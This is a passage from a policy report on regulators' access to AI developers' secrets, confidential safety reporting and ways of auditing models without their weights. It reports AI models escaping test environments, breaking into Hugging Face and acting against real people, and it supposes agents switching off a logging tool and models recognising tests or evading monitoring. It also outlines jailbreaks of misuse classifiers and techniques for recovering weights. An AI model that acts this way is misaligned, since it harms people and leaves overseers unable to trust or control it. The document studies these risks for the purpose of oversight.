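| Model weights | Foreign governments, criminals, rivals | Run the model without the developer's monitoring | Indefinitely, since nobody can recall a copy |
| Training methods | Rivals, foreign AI programmes | Build a comparable model sooner and more cheaply | Until the method is common knowledge or obsolete |
| Unfixed vulnerabilities | Anyone planning an attack | Get past a particular defence | Until the developer fixes them |
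| Details of safeguards | Anyone planning an attack | Search for weaknesses | Until the developer redesigns the safeguards |
| Summary reports | Rivals, investors | Guess at the company's plans | Usually months |

Theft of model weights is the main concern because the thief gets the finished product. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) observes that the incentive to steal weights grows as models become more powerful and more expensive to develop. A stolen password is less serious because the developer can cancel the account once it notices the theft.

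Until the flaws are fixed, vulnerability findings are more dangerous than descriptions of safeguards, because they save an attacker from having to find the flaws. Charnock and colleagues point out that a misaligned model could also use details of how it is monitored to evade that monitoring.

In an account of its security, METR (2026) sorts the data it holds into four levels of sensitivity. The most sensitive level includes information about model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents, and it ranks above passwords for unreleased models. This complicates the bottom row of the table, because a report to a state about a safety incident could contain material from METR's top level. A summary is low-risk only if its author leaves out such details.

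### Breaches of regulators

Governments have only just begun to collect reports on internal AI use, so the best evidence on these risks comes from other industries. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises more than 1,000 American banks. Hackers had access to about 150,000 of its emails from May 2023 until early 2025, according to Fortune (2025). S&P Global reports that the OCC learned of the suspicious activity from Microsoft. The OCC (2025) told Congress that the emails included "highly sensitive information" about banks' financial condition that examiners used in their work.

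The Paypers reported that bank officials feared the emails would also reveal weaknesses in the banks' own cyber defences. Villasenor warned of the same danger for AI companies. The breach also made supervision harder, because JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America paused some electronic sharing with the OCC.

For several days in January 2024, an intruder had access to a device at the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. The device was connected to the system where chemical plants filed their security plans and vulnerability assessments. CISA (2024) found no evidence that the intruder had taken data or moved beyond the device. The files were encrypted, and the intruder could not reach the keys. CISA still had to warn companies that had filed as far back as 2007, and there would have been less to steal if it had deleted old submissions.

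In June 2026 hackers stole data from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the American insurance regulators' association. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in Oracle software that also let them into more than 100 other organisations. SC Media's *NAIC confirms cyberattack after ShinyHunters claims 3.1TB data theft* (2026) reports that, according to the association, the stolen data included public financial reports, credit-rating data on insurers' investments and outdated technical files. The hackers claimed to have personal information as well, and leaked the data online.

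Governments were still losing data that autumn. Associated Press' *Canada Confirms Government Data Stolen in Cyberattack* (2026) reported that a breach of Canadian government networks affected about 125,000 documents. *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that an AI-assisted attack on the Commission exposed the names and email addresses of people who used one of its training websites. The Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models, but the breach of a training website is weak evidence that the office's own files are at risk.

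### Breaches of developers and evaluators

AI developers can also lose secrets to their own employees. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, stole thousands of pages about the hardware and software that Google uses to train large models. Prosecutors said the thefts began while a Chinese start-up was trying to hire him. In August 2026 a judge upheld his convictions for trade-secret theft but threw out those for economic espionage, because prosecutors had not shown that he intended or knew his conduct would benefit China's government (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). A ban on outside inspectors would not have stopped Ding, because he had authorized access as an employee.

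The best evidence for the objection is an incident at Anthropic. In April 2026, a small group from a private online forum reportedly gained access to the company's restricted Mythos model on the day the company announced it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group located the model with the help of data from a breach at another AI company, Mercor. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had affected its own systems.

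The account comes from an anonymous source and is supported by screenshots and a live demonstration. If it is correct, access that Anthropic had granted for evaluation gave outsiders a way to reach Mythos. But no regulator had required that access. Anthropic itself had also exposed details of Mythos in a publicly accessible database before the announcement (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*).

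METR had two near misses of its own in the same period. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of computing credits over three weeks. The researcher whose key they stole had no access to sensitive data, which limited the damage. In May, METR learned that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. A bug had left some confidential model outputs exposed to anyone who discovered the flaw. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR found no evidence that the hackers had exploited it.

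Testing by outsiders also creates a risk that the model itself will escape. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet from, or while interacting with, the test environment of an outside evaluator, Irregular. Reuters reported that Anthropic attributed the incidents to a misconfiguration and paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks. Keeping tests in-house would not remove this risk, since OpenAI's models escaped from tests that OpenAI ran itself.

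### How much exposure outsiders add

Giving a few outside evaluators access adds less risk if thousands of people can already use the model. A security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access to Mythos in April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes 11 months in which contractors used Anthropic's models without the filters meant to stop the models from helping with biological weapons. Neither figure measures how many of a developer's own staff can use its unreleased models or copy the weights. Without those numbers, outsiders can't calculate how much exposure the evaluators would add.

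Suppose 2,000 employees can use a model and 20 people can copy its weights. Letting five outside evaluators use the model adds 0.25 per cent to the first group, while letting them copy the weights adds 25 per cent to the second. Most evaluations require using the model but not copying its weights.

The number of people with access is a crude measure of risk. A developer controls its employees' laptops and can watch for unusual activity, but it may have little control over an evaluator's equipment. One evaluator may also hold credentials from several developers, as METR has.

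### Who pays for a leak

Under the federal Trade Secrets Act, an official who discloses a company's secrets without authority can face up to a year in prison and must be fired. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that the Act does not let the company sue. The Act is also little help after a hack, because an official whose account is hacked has not disclosed anything. It covers only federal officials, but the reports on internal use now go to states.

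Suing the government for carelessness is difficult. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some negligence suits but excludes decisions that involve policy judgement, and government lawyers would argue that how much an agency spends on security is such a decision. After the 2015 theft of federal personnel records that Villasenor cites, which affected 21.5 million people, victims sued under the Privacy Act and the government settled for $63 million. That act protects individuals, so a developer could not use it to recover the value of a training method. States are generally immune from damages suits in federal court, and they set the terms for suits against them in their own courts.

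After the chemical-plant intrusion, CISA asked companies to help notify people whose details they had submitted, and said the companies would do so "without compensation or opportunity to file a claim".

A developer can negotiate better terms with a private auditor, particularly in Illinois, where the developer chooses and pays the firm. The contract can set security standards and make the auditor liable for a leak. But the auditor can pay only as much as its assets and insurance cover. If a stolen method were worth $500 million and the auditor had $20 million in assets and insurance, the developer would bear the other $480 million. The developer may not be able to recover the loss from the thief either. The judge in Ding's case ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison (Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US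 prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

Most of the commercial loss would therefore fall on the developer, so it is fair for the developer to want a say in how an overseer stores the developer's information. If thieves used stolen weights in an attack, the victims would also suffer losses, which no contract between the developer and an auditor covers.

### Flaws that outsiders have found

Keeping outsiders away also weakens security, because developers miss flaws in their own defences. In 2026 David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that he found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did similar work at OpenAI for three weeks and also found new vulnerabilities, according to a summary METR published in October.

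Government testers have had similar results. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government institutes access to non-public versions of the classifiers that screen for misuse. The testers found ways around the classifiers, and the companies used those findings to strengthen their safeguards.

These reviews show that skilled outsiders can find problems that staff missed. They are weaker evidence that outside access improves security overall, because nobody knows whether an attacker would have found the same flaws. The two METR reviews also examined how the companies monitor AI agents, so they do not show how well either company protects its weights from theft. Both companies gave the testers access voluntarily. An auditor hired only to satisfy a law might be less skilled, and would still have to store its findings somewhere.

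### Which kinds of sharing survive

The security objection is decisive against giving a regulator its own copy of model weights, because a leak would be irreversible and examiners can test a model through remote access or a secure enclave while the weights stay with the developer. The objection is nearly as strong against a central store of training methods or of every developer's detailed security arrangements. A regulator rarely needs the full training method to judge whether a model is dangerous. Instead of collecting security plans, it can ask whether a competent outsider has tested a company's defences.

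Testers can give the details of any vulnerabilities they find only to the developer, while the regulator receives the number of serious flaws, their general type and the date by which the developer fixed them. Hackers who broke into the regulator would then learn that a developer had once had a problem, but not how to exploit it.

For summary reports, the objection justifies taking precautions. An agency can encrypt the reports, keep them out of email and delete them on a schedule. It can also restrict who reads them, much as Stix and colleagues propose sharing critical information only with selected recipients such as cleared company staff and relevant agencies. Laws against disclosure would deter officials from leaking but would not stop a hacker.

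Evaluators' accounts need tighter limits because a stolen login could expose a model that the public cannot use. The developer can restrict each account to the task, record what its holder does and cancel it when the work ends. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes new security practices for outside evaluators, which suggests the company considers the risk manageable.

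Incident reports are the hardest case because a regulator may need to know about a flaw before the developer has fixed it. A state could accept a short first report that describes the harm but not the technique, then require the rest once the flaw is fixed.

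## Confidential reports to government

A confidential channel lets a developer give information to a regulator or auditor who is not allowed to share it. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish their assessments of risk from internal use. Amendments instead required developers to send the state confidential summaries, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York later adopted much the same arrangement.

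Developers fear that secrets they report to government in confidence will leak. Many critics are more worried that companies will use confidential reporting to withhold facts the public needs.

### How a summary travels

Suppose a developer finds that its in-house coding agents have been switching off a logging tool. It corrects the behaviour with a new training method and describes both in its quarterly summary to California. The behaviour matters for public safety, while the method is a valuable trade secret.

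The developer files the summary through the secure portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. It does not have to mark the method as secret or justify keeping it secret, because the whole summary is exempt from public-records requests. Cal OES could therefore withhold both the description of the method and the sentence about the logging tool. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), by contrast, requires federal agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

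The rules for each later stage are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the EU's AI Act and public-access rules:

| Stage | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Only staff with a specific need to know may read it | Only staff authorised to know may read it | Authorities must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it |
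| Sharing within government | The sharing clause does not mention internal-use summaries | Allowed at the office's discretion | Allowed between authorities, which must keep it confidential |
| Request from the public | Exempt | Exempt | The Commission may refuse to protect commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favours release |

California's sharing clause lets officials send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. They must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets first. Because the clause omits internal-use summaries, Cal OES could conclude that it may not share them, or that it may share them without following the clause. New York's regulator may share the summaries and may choose whether to consider trade secrets when it does.

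A summary that New York passes to another government body stays exempt from New York's public-records law. But that law does not bind federal agencies or other states. If New York sent the summary to the US Commerce Department and a journalist requested it there, federal law would govern the request.

New York's exemption also contains an apparent drafting error. It protects reports on internal use made under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature evidently intended. If the court did not, the developer could rely on New York's general exemption for information whose release would cause substantial competitive injury. That exemption would protect the training method, but perhaps not the information about the logging tool.

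### Federal protection after *Argus Leader*

Two federal laws would protect a summary held by the Commerce Department. The Trade Secrets Act punishes officials for unauthorised disclosure, and Exemption 4 of FOIA lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. Courts generally read the Act as covering at least as much as the exemption, so an official who may refuse a request under Exemption 4 usually has to refuse it.

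For 45 years, most courts held that information companies had to submit was confidential only if releasing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get similar information later. In 2011 the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food-stamp payments. The newspaper won at trial because the evidence of harm was too weak, and a grocers' trade association took over the appeal.

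In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test by six votes to three. Information is now confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is required.

The ruling helps developers most with facts that are private but not especially valuable. Under the old test, an agency might have had to release the number of employees who can use an unreleased model, because few competitors could profit from knowing it. Now the developer may need to show only that it keeps the number private and that the agency promised to do the same.

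Harm still matters to some extent, because a 2016 amendment lets an agency withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. The amendment came too late to apply to the food-stamp request. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the Second Circuit held that harm to a company's commercial interests is enough, and allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to withhold parts of its records on a muscular dystrophy drug.

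A federal agency normally has to warn a company before releasing material the company has marked as confidential, and consider its objections. If the agency still plans to release the material, the company can sue to stop it, in a case known as a reverse-FOIA suit. A journalist whose request fails can sue as well. In California, a requester would have much less to argue about, because the exemption does not depend on what a summary contains.

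### Confidentiality under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 78* requires the European Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Its second paragraph, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*, allows authorities to request only data strictly necessary for their work. According to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, confidentiality is meant to encourage "trustful and constructive cooperation".

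The Act also divides information by audience, so that fewer people see the more sensitive information. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes how developers of general-purpose models prepare technical documents for the authorities, separate information for companies that build on the model, and a summary of the training content for the public.

A critique published by Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this arrangement favours companies, because merely asserting confidentiality is often enough to obstruct access. It also treats "strictly necessary" as a test that regulators must meet before they disclose anything, but in the article those words limit what authorities may ask for. The complaint about unproven confidentiality claims is more serious, and the best available evidence on it is the record of drug and chemical regulation.

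### Drug companies and their regulators

Before a company tests a new drug on people in the United States, it must send the FDA its animal results, manufacturing details and trial plan, and then wait 30 days. To sell the drug, it must submit full study reports, the drug's composition and its manufacturing method. No state asks an AI developer for anything comparable. The FDA also keeps more secret at the start, since it will not confirm that an application to begin trials exists unless its existence is already public.

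After the FDA approves a new drug, it publishes its reviewers' reports with the confidential parts removed. Companies may mark passages as confidential, but the agency's rules do not require it to accept those markings. The FDA defines trade secrets narrowly, as things like the formulas and processes used to make a product. Trial results generally fall outside that definition, though some may still qualify as confidential commercial information.

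Some of the clearest figures on over-claiming come from the European Medicines Agency, which in October 2016 began publishing the clinical reports behind its decisions and let companies propose redactions for commercial reasons. In the first year, the agency accepted about 24 per cent of those proposals, and only about 0.01 per cent of the 1.3 million published pages contained such a redaction. Some companies may have been cautious rather than dishonest, but if the agency had accepted every proposal, companies would have withheld far more than it considered justified.

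In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice let the European Medicines Agency release a clinical study report because the manufacturer, PTC Therapeutics, had not shown specifically how the release would harm it. A European regulator can therefore reject an unsupported claim of secrecy, at least for medicines, but no comparable record exists yet for AI.

American drug regulation also shows what can happen when only the regulator and the company know about a problem. For years, the FDA's letters declining to approve a drug were generally confidential, and companies chose what to announce. In the *BMJ*, FDA staff compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases, which contained about 14 per cent of the FDA's statements about the drugs' deficiencies (Lurie et al., 2015). Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients taking the drug, and only one company mentioned this. The FDA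 began publishing such letters in 2025.

Spina Alì and Yu, in *Artificial Intelligence between Transparency and Secrecy*, propose borrowing some of the pharmaceutical sector's solutions for AI. AI regulators could easily adopt the FDA's practice of deciding for itself what is secret. But they would lack the FDA's bargaining power over a developer that uses a model only in-house, because that developer needs no approval to sell it.

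### Chemical and pesticide companies

A company that plans to make a new industrial chemical must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days beforehand. It reports the chemical's identity, intended uses and expected volume, how workers might be exposed, and any safety test results it has.

Before 2016, companies could claim most of this as confidential with little risk that anyone would check. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that about 95 per cent of notices for new chemicals contained some confidential material. The EPA challenged only about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of those. This suggests that companies made some claims they were not prepared to defend. It does not show that nearly all confidentiality claims were baseless, because the EPA chose ones that already looked doubtful.

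Congress tightened the rules in 2016. A company must now certify that it has a reasonable basis to believe disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, and must justify most confidentiality claims when it files them. The EPA has 90 days to review nearly all claims to keep secret the identity of a chemical already on the market, and a sample of at least 25 per cent of most other claims. Protection generally lasts ten years unless the company renews it. Health and safety studies get almost no protection, except for details such as manufacturing processes.

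If the EPA rejects a confidentiality claim, it normally gives the company 30 days' notice, during which the company can sue to prevent release. The agency can also disclose protected information when necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. Doctors and emergency responders can get confidential information they need to treat patients or deal with a spill.

Pesticide law keeps data from competitors in a different way. Since 1978, the rules that the Supreme Court considered in *Monsanto* have made most health and safety data on registered pesticides available to the public. But the EPA may not knowingly give a company's unpublished data to multinational pesticide producers, so people who request it must affirm that they are not acting for one, and lying about this is a crime. A determined competitor could still use an intermediary, but the restriction lets independent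 scientists examine the data without the EPA publishing it to everyone.

The four arrangements compare as follows:

| What the company files | Must it justify secrecy? | Does the agency check? | Are safety results public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug applications | When the FDA asks | Yes, before release | Largely, after approval |
| Notices of new chemicals | Usually, when it files | Yes, at least a sample | Yes, with narrow exceptions |
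| Pesticide data | When the EPA asks | Yes, before release | Yes, but not to multinational producers |
| California's internal-use summaries | No | No | No |

The form of a report can also affect how much companies withhold. Hattingh says oil and gas fracking companies have also made broad secrecy claims. In 2015 the EPA found that more than 70 per cent of companies' reports to FracFocus, a public registry, withheld at least one ingredient. Konschnik and Dayalu (2016) found that companies withheld ingredients far less often when they could list all the chemicals in a well together, without saying which commercial product each one came from. An AI developer might likewise agree to publish a list of the safety tests it ran across all its internal models if it did not have to say which model each test was run on.

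### Redactions that nobody has to check

Developers decide what to redact from the safety frameworks they must publish. SB 53 allows redactions that are "necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. But the law includes no procedure for the state to see the redacted text or dispute a redaction.

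Hattingh criticised this weakness while SB 53 was still a bill. An honest redaction can still hide what readers most need. For example, a developer might invent a safety test so simple that a competitor could copy it after reading one sentence about it. The developer could lawfully redact the entire description, leaving outsiders unable to judge whether the test works. Another company might redact a passage because it is embarrassing, knowing that nobody will make it prove the passage contains a trade secret.

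Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a partial solution in an earlier version of New York's law, which gave the attorney general and the state's homeland security division access to unredacted safety protocols and required an annual independent audit. The 2026 amendments replaced the access provision with redaction rules almost identical to California's and dropped the audit. The new regulator can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so it might restore some of the government's access.

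Unnecessary redactions break the law, and a state still has some means of challenging them. California's attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to publish a compliant document, and could probably obtain the full text during such a case. But someone would first have to suspect a problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

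Hattingh proposes a regular procedure for contesting redactions:

1. The developer sends its redactions to the attorney general with a justification for each.
2. The attorney general assesses them against the legal standard.
3. If the attorney general objects, the developer can respond and suggest another way to inform the public.
4. The developer publishes the revised document.

Legislators could make the review optional or compulsory, and could assign it to an independent body. In some cases involving chemicals, federal law lets members of the public petition for a review.

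Legislators could pair this procedure with Hattingh's public-interest exception for facts about catastrophic risk. They could also list what always stays secret, such as model weights, and what never does, such as the descriptions readers need to judge whether safety tests are adequate. Hattingh notes that California's law on public resources already denies trade-secret protection to certain health and safety data.

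The review procedure carries little risk of a takings claim because competitors still could not see the redacted passages. Publishing a secret under the exception, however, might require compensation. A state could therefore adopt the review procedure immediately and use the exception only when the developer and the attorney general cannot find a less revealing way to describe the risk.

Reviewing a sample, as the EPA does, would keep the work manageable. If a framework contains 40 redactions, 10 of them unjustified, an official who checks 10 at random has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one unjustified redaction. If only one of the 40 is unjustified, the chance drops to 25 per cent. Sampling would therefore catch a company that habitually over-claims, but would probably miss a single crucial redaction, so officials could always check redactions in certain passages, such as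 those on failed safety tests.

### SB 53 in its first year

California's reporting system was already running when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the state said the incident did not meet the threshold for a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The state's view settles the question in practice, although no court has ruled on it. The threshold is high partly because the amendments that made internal-use summaries confidential also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

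OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily. In August it asked California to extend SB 53, which it had opposed before the law passed, to models still in training or testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident covers conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The definition would not cover a model that defeated OpenAI's own monitoring but never left the company's network, though OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection against models that get around internal security.

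The Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, in November 2026, a little over a year after the governor signed SB 53. It describes a law under which companies are supposed to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify their claims. The study is mainly a guide for officials rather than a measurement of how well developers have complied. It treats basic questions as still open, including how detailed published frameworks should be and how officials should prioritize incident reports. It also concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

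Verification is weakest for internal use. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports, but not their internal-use summaries. Charnock and colleagues add that the law does not specify what information about internal models developers should disclose. A developer could therefore send four vague summaries a year, and Cal OES could leave them all unread, without either clearly breaking the law.

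The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* generally favours the law's limited scope but warns that the summaries could become a bureaucratic formality unless Cal OES analyses them and shares what it learns. Developers must file them even when nothing has changed. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, argues that incident reports have a similar weakness because state laws do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a developer must keep.

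Outsiders may never find out how well the summaries work. From January 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual report with anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed, but the report does not have to cover internal use. New York's annual reports, which start in 2028, may include anything the regulator considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The regulator could therefore publish how many summaries it received and how many led to further questions, without revealing what any company wrote.

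### What secrecy buys and what it costs

Keeping mandatory reports confidential is a good answer to the fear that competitors will read them. It also largely answers the takings objection, if the law clearly guarantees secrecy and the guarantee still applies when one agency shares a report with another. New York's broad sharing power weakens this answer, but its regulator could avoid the problem by sending a summary only to bodies that agree in writing to equivalent protection.

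Officials can also take secrets with them when they change jobs. Frontier AI policy is a small field, and since working on the Carnegie study, one of its writers has joined Cal OES and another has joined Anthropic. Neither move suggests wrongdoing. But an official who reads five developers' summaries and later joins one of them would still know what the other four wrote. A state could reduce this risk by making such officials wait before they join a developer.

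Keeping reports confidential does less to address concerns about compelled speech, because a court may still object if the state makes a developer give opinions, even in private. Confidentiality also does not give an agency legal authority it lacks, make a ban on an experiment less restrictive, or protect the agency's files from hackers.

Confidentiality has a mixed effect on candour. A developer that expects no publicity has less reason to avoid looking for problems in its own models. However, SB 53 does not stop the attorney general from using a confidential summary as evidence against the company that filed it, so lawyers may advise engineers to write as little as possible. A legislature could encourage fuller reports by barring penalties based only on a problem that the developer reported promptly and fixed.

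When reports are confidential, the public cannot check the regulator's work. If Cal OES received the summary about the logging tool and did nothing, independent researchers could not point out that the new training method had only taught the agents to hide their behaviour better. Other developers would not learn to look for the same problem. Customers and investors would know only what the company chose to announce, much like investors in the drug companies that Lurie and colleagues studied.

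Much of this loss could be temporary, because many commercial secrets soon lose their value. A New York bill from 2024 would have made companies specify which parts of their filings should stay exempt from the state's public-records law and for how long, up to three years. To keep an exemption longer, companies would have had to reapply at least 60 days before it ended, as Reinvent Albany's *Limits Commercial FOIL Exemption* (2024) explains. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act sets such a limit, so a summary from 2026 could still be exempt in 2040, when the training method it describes may be widely known.

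## Examining a model without obtaining its weights

A regulator that reads a confidential report depends on what the developer chose to write. It could learn more by testing the model itself, and most tests do not require a copy of the weights. Such testing is difficult because the developer wants to protect its model, while the regulator wants to hide its questions so that nobody can train the model to pass.

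### Levels of access

An auditor's access can range from reading a model's answers to holding its weights. Each increase in access lets the auditor answer more questions but also exposes more of the developer's property.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Whether the model does something dangerous when asked | Answers that a rival could use as training data |
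| Probabilities | How close the model came to giving a different answer | Richer training data, and possibly part of the final layer |
| Reasoning traces | How the model approached a task, including signs that it recognised a test | Ways of solving problems that a rival could imitate |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Whether a little extra training uncovers a hidden ability or removes a safeguard | Use of a more dangerous version of the model |
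| Activations, viewed on the developer's machines | Whether the model holds knowledge that it does not reveal | The model's design and, with enough recordings, its weights |
| Weights | All of the above, without the developer seeing the test | The whole model |

A model's output probabilities can help an auditor detect rare behaviour. Suppose a model agrees to a dangerous request once in 10,000 attempts. An auditor who asks 1,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it agree, but could often spot the risk by asking once and checking the probabilities. The probabilities can also reveal details of the model itself. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues used a commercial interface to reconstruct the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20.

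A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while it works through a problem. It is useful evidence, but the model's stated reasons may not match the computation that produced its answer. Fine-tuning, which changes the model through further training, provides evidence that doesn't depend on those stated reasons. If a model fails a hacking test and then passes after training on a few hundred examples, it probably had much of the ability already.

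Activations are the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it runs. Recording them can reveal the model's weights. Many layers multiply their inputs by a grid of weights. If such a layer has 8,192 inputs, an auditor could solve for every weight in the grid, apart from rounding errors, by recording the layer's inputs and outputs for 8,192 suitably varied tokens (words or parts of words), about as much text as a long magazine article.

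*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes giving evaluators the results of approved analyses, such as a score for whether the model is suppressing an ability, but not the raw weights. The system would also limit how much information could leave it. The paper describes the underlying hardware as ready for use, but the interface for evaluators is still a design that has to be built and tested.

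Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that auditors need access to more than a model's outputs to do a rigorous job. Later that year, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treated output access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because it works for any kind of model and shows how the system behaves in practice. Outputs are less reliable evidence of that behavior if a model can tell when someone is testing it.

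Auditors have since found serious problems using queries alone, mainly because developers let them query systems that the public could not. According to Charnock and colleagues, government testers got past Anthropic's and OpenAI's misuse classifiers by hiding instructions in text that a model would read and by disguising requests with ciphers. The testers also found "universal" jailbreaks, which defeat safeguards across many kinds of request.

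These results show that auditors can prove a safeguard fails with access only to a model's outputs. To rule out a hidden ability, they still need deeper access, which usually goes to people with close ties to the developer. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights to keep a test secret.

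### Three technical arrangements

A regulator can examine a model without taking a copy in three main ways:

| Arrangement | What goes in | What comes out | Whom the two sides must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote session | The auditor's questions or code, which the developer can see | Answers, and a log of every query | The developer, to connect the right model and not to train on the questions |
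| Secure enclave | Encrypted weights and an encrypted test | An agreed result, with a signed record of what ran | The chip makers, and whoever has physical control of the machine |
| Cryptographic proof | The weights, and a test that the developer can normally see | A score, and a proof that others can check | The mathematics, and the software that implements it |

### A remote session

In a remote session, the developer sets up an account on its own hardware and agrees with the auditor on the tests, the time limit and the depth of access. The auditor sends questions or a program, and the developer's machines run the model, record each query and return the results. The developer closes the account when the work ends.

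This is the cheapest arrangement, because the model runs at its normal speed and nobody has to rewrite it. It also works for the largest models. The four developers that let METR use their strongest in-house models in 2026 did not have to hand over weights. Auditors can also examine training data remotely. EleutherAI describes a third-party evaluation that searched more than 200,000 training documents for the names of biological agents. The search found most of the documents containing "subtilis", part of the name of a common bacterium, but was less precise for the other terms.

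The log protects the developer because it can show whether an auditor tried to copy the model's behaviour on a large scale, but it also contains the auditor's questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing methods were especially poor at protecting evaluators' secrets. A developer may accidentally break a promise not to keep the questions. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test material in about half of the 31 models it examined.

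The developer also knows which account belongs to the auditor. A dishonest developer could connect that account to a better-behaved model or add an extra filter, and the auditor would see only plausible answers.

Tests that give a model tools create another problem, because the tools may run on the evaluator's machines even if the weights stay with the developer. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. The institute had given the agents internet access to imitate the tools of a real attacker. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had resumed most of its work by October.

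Contracts and physical security can reduce some of these risks. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, recommend combining technical protections with non-disclosure agreements and on-site tests under strict rules. If the developer runs the computer, none of these measures hides the questions from it, and hiding them is the main advantage of an enclave.

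### A secure enclave

A secure enclave is hardware that runs a computation while hiding the data and code from others, including the machine's owner. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip. The chip uses this number to sign a list of fingerprints of the software it is running, and outsiders can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. The chip also encrypts its working memory with a temporary key.

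Trask and colleagues describe how two organisations can use an enclave to run a test:

1. One side rents and starts the machine. It can switch the machine off, but gets no other special powers.
2. Each side asks for the signed list of software and compares it with the software it expects.
3. The developer uploads the encrypted weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads the encrypted test and the code that analyses the answers.
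4. Each side reviews the other's code. The owner can black out secret passages if they use only approved functions that cannot send data out of the enclave.
5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, sends the result to the agreed recipient and shuts down.

In an early trial, administrative work took most of the time. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot by the non-profit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute. They tested GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, on five rows of biology data. The session took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds.

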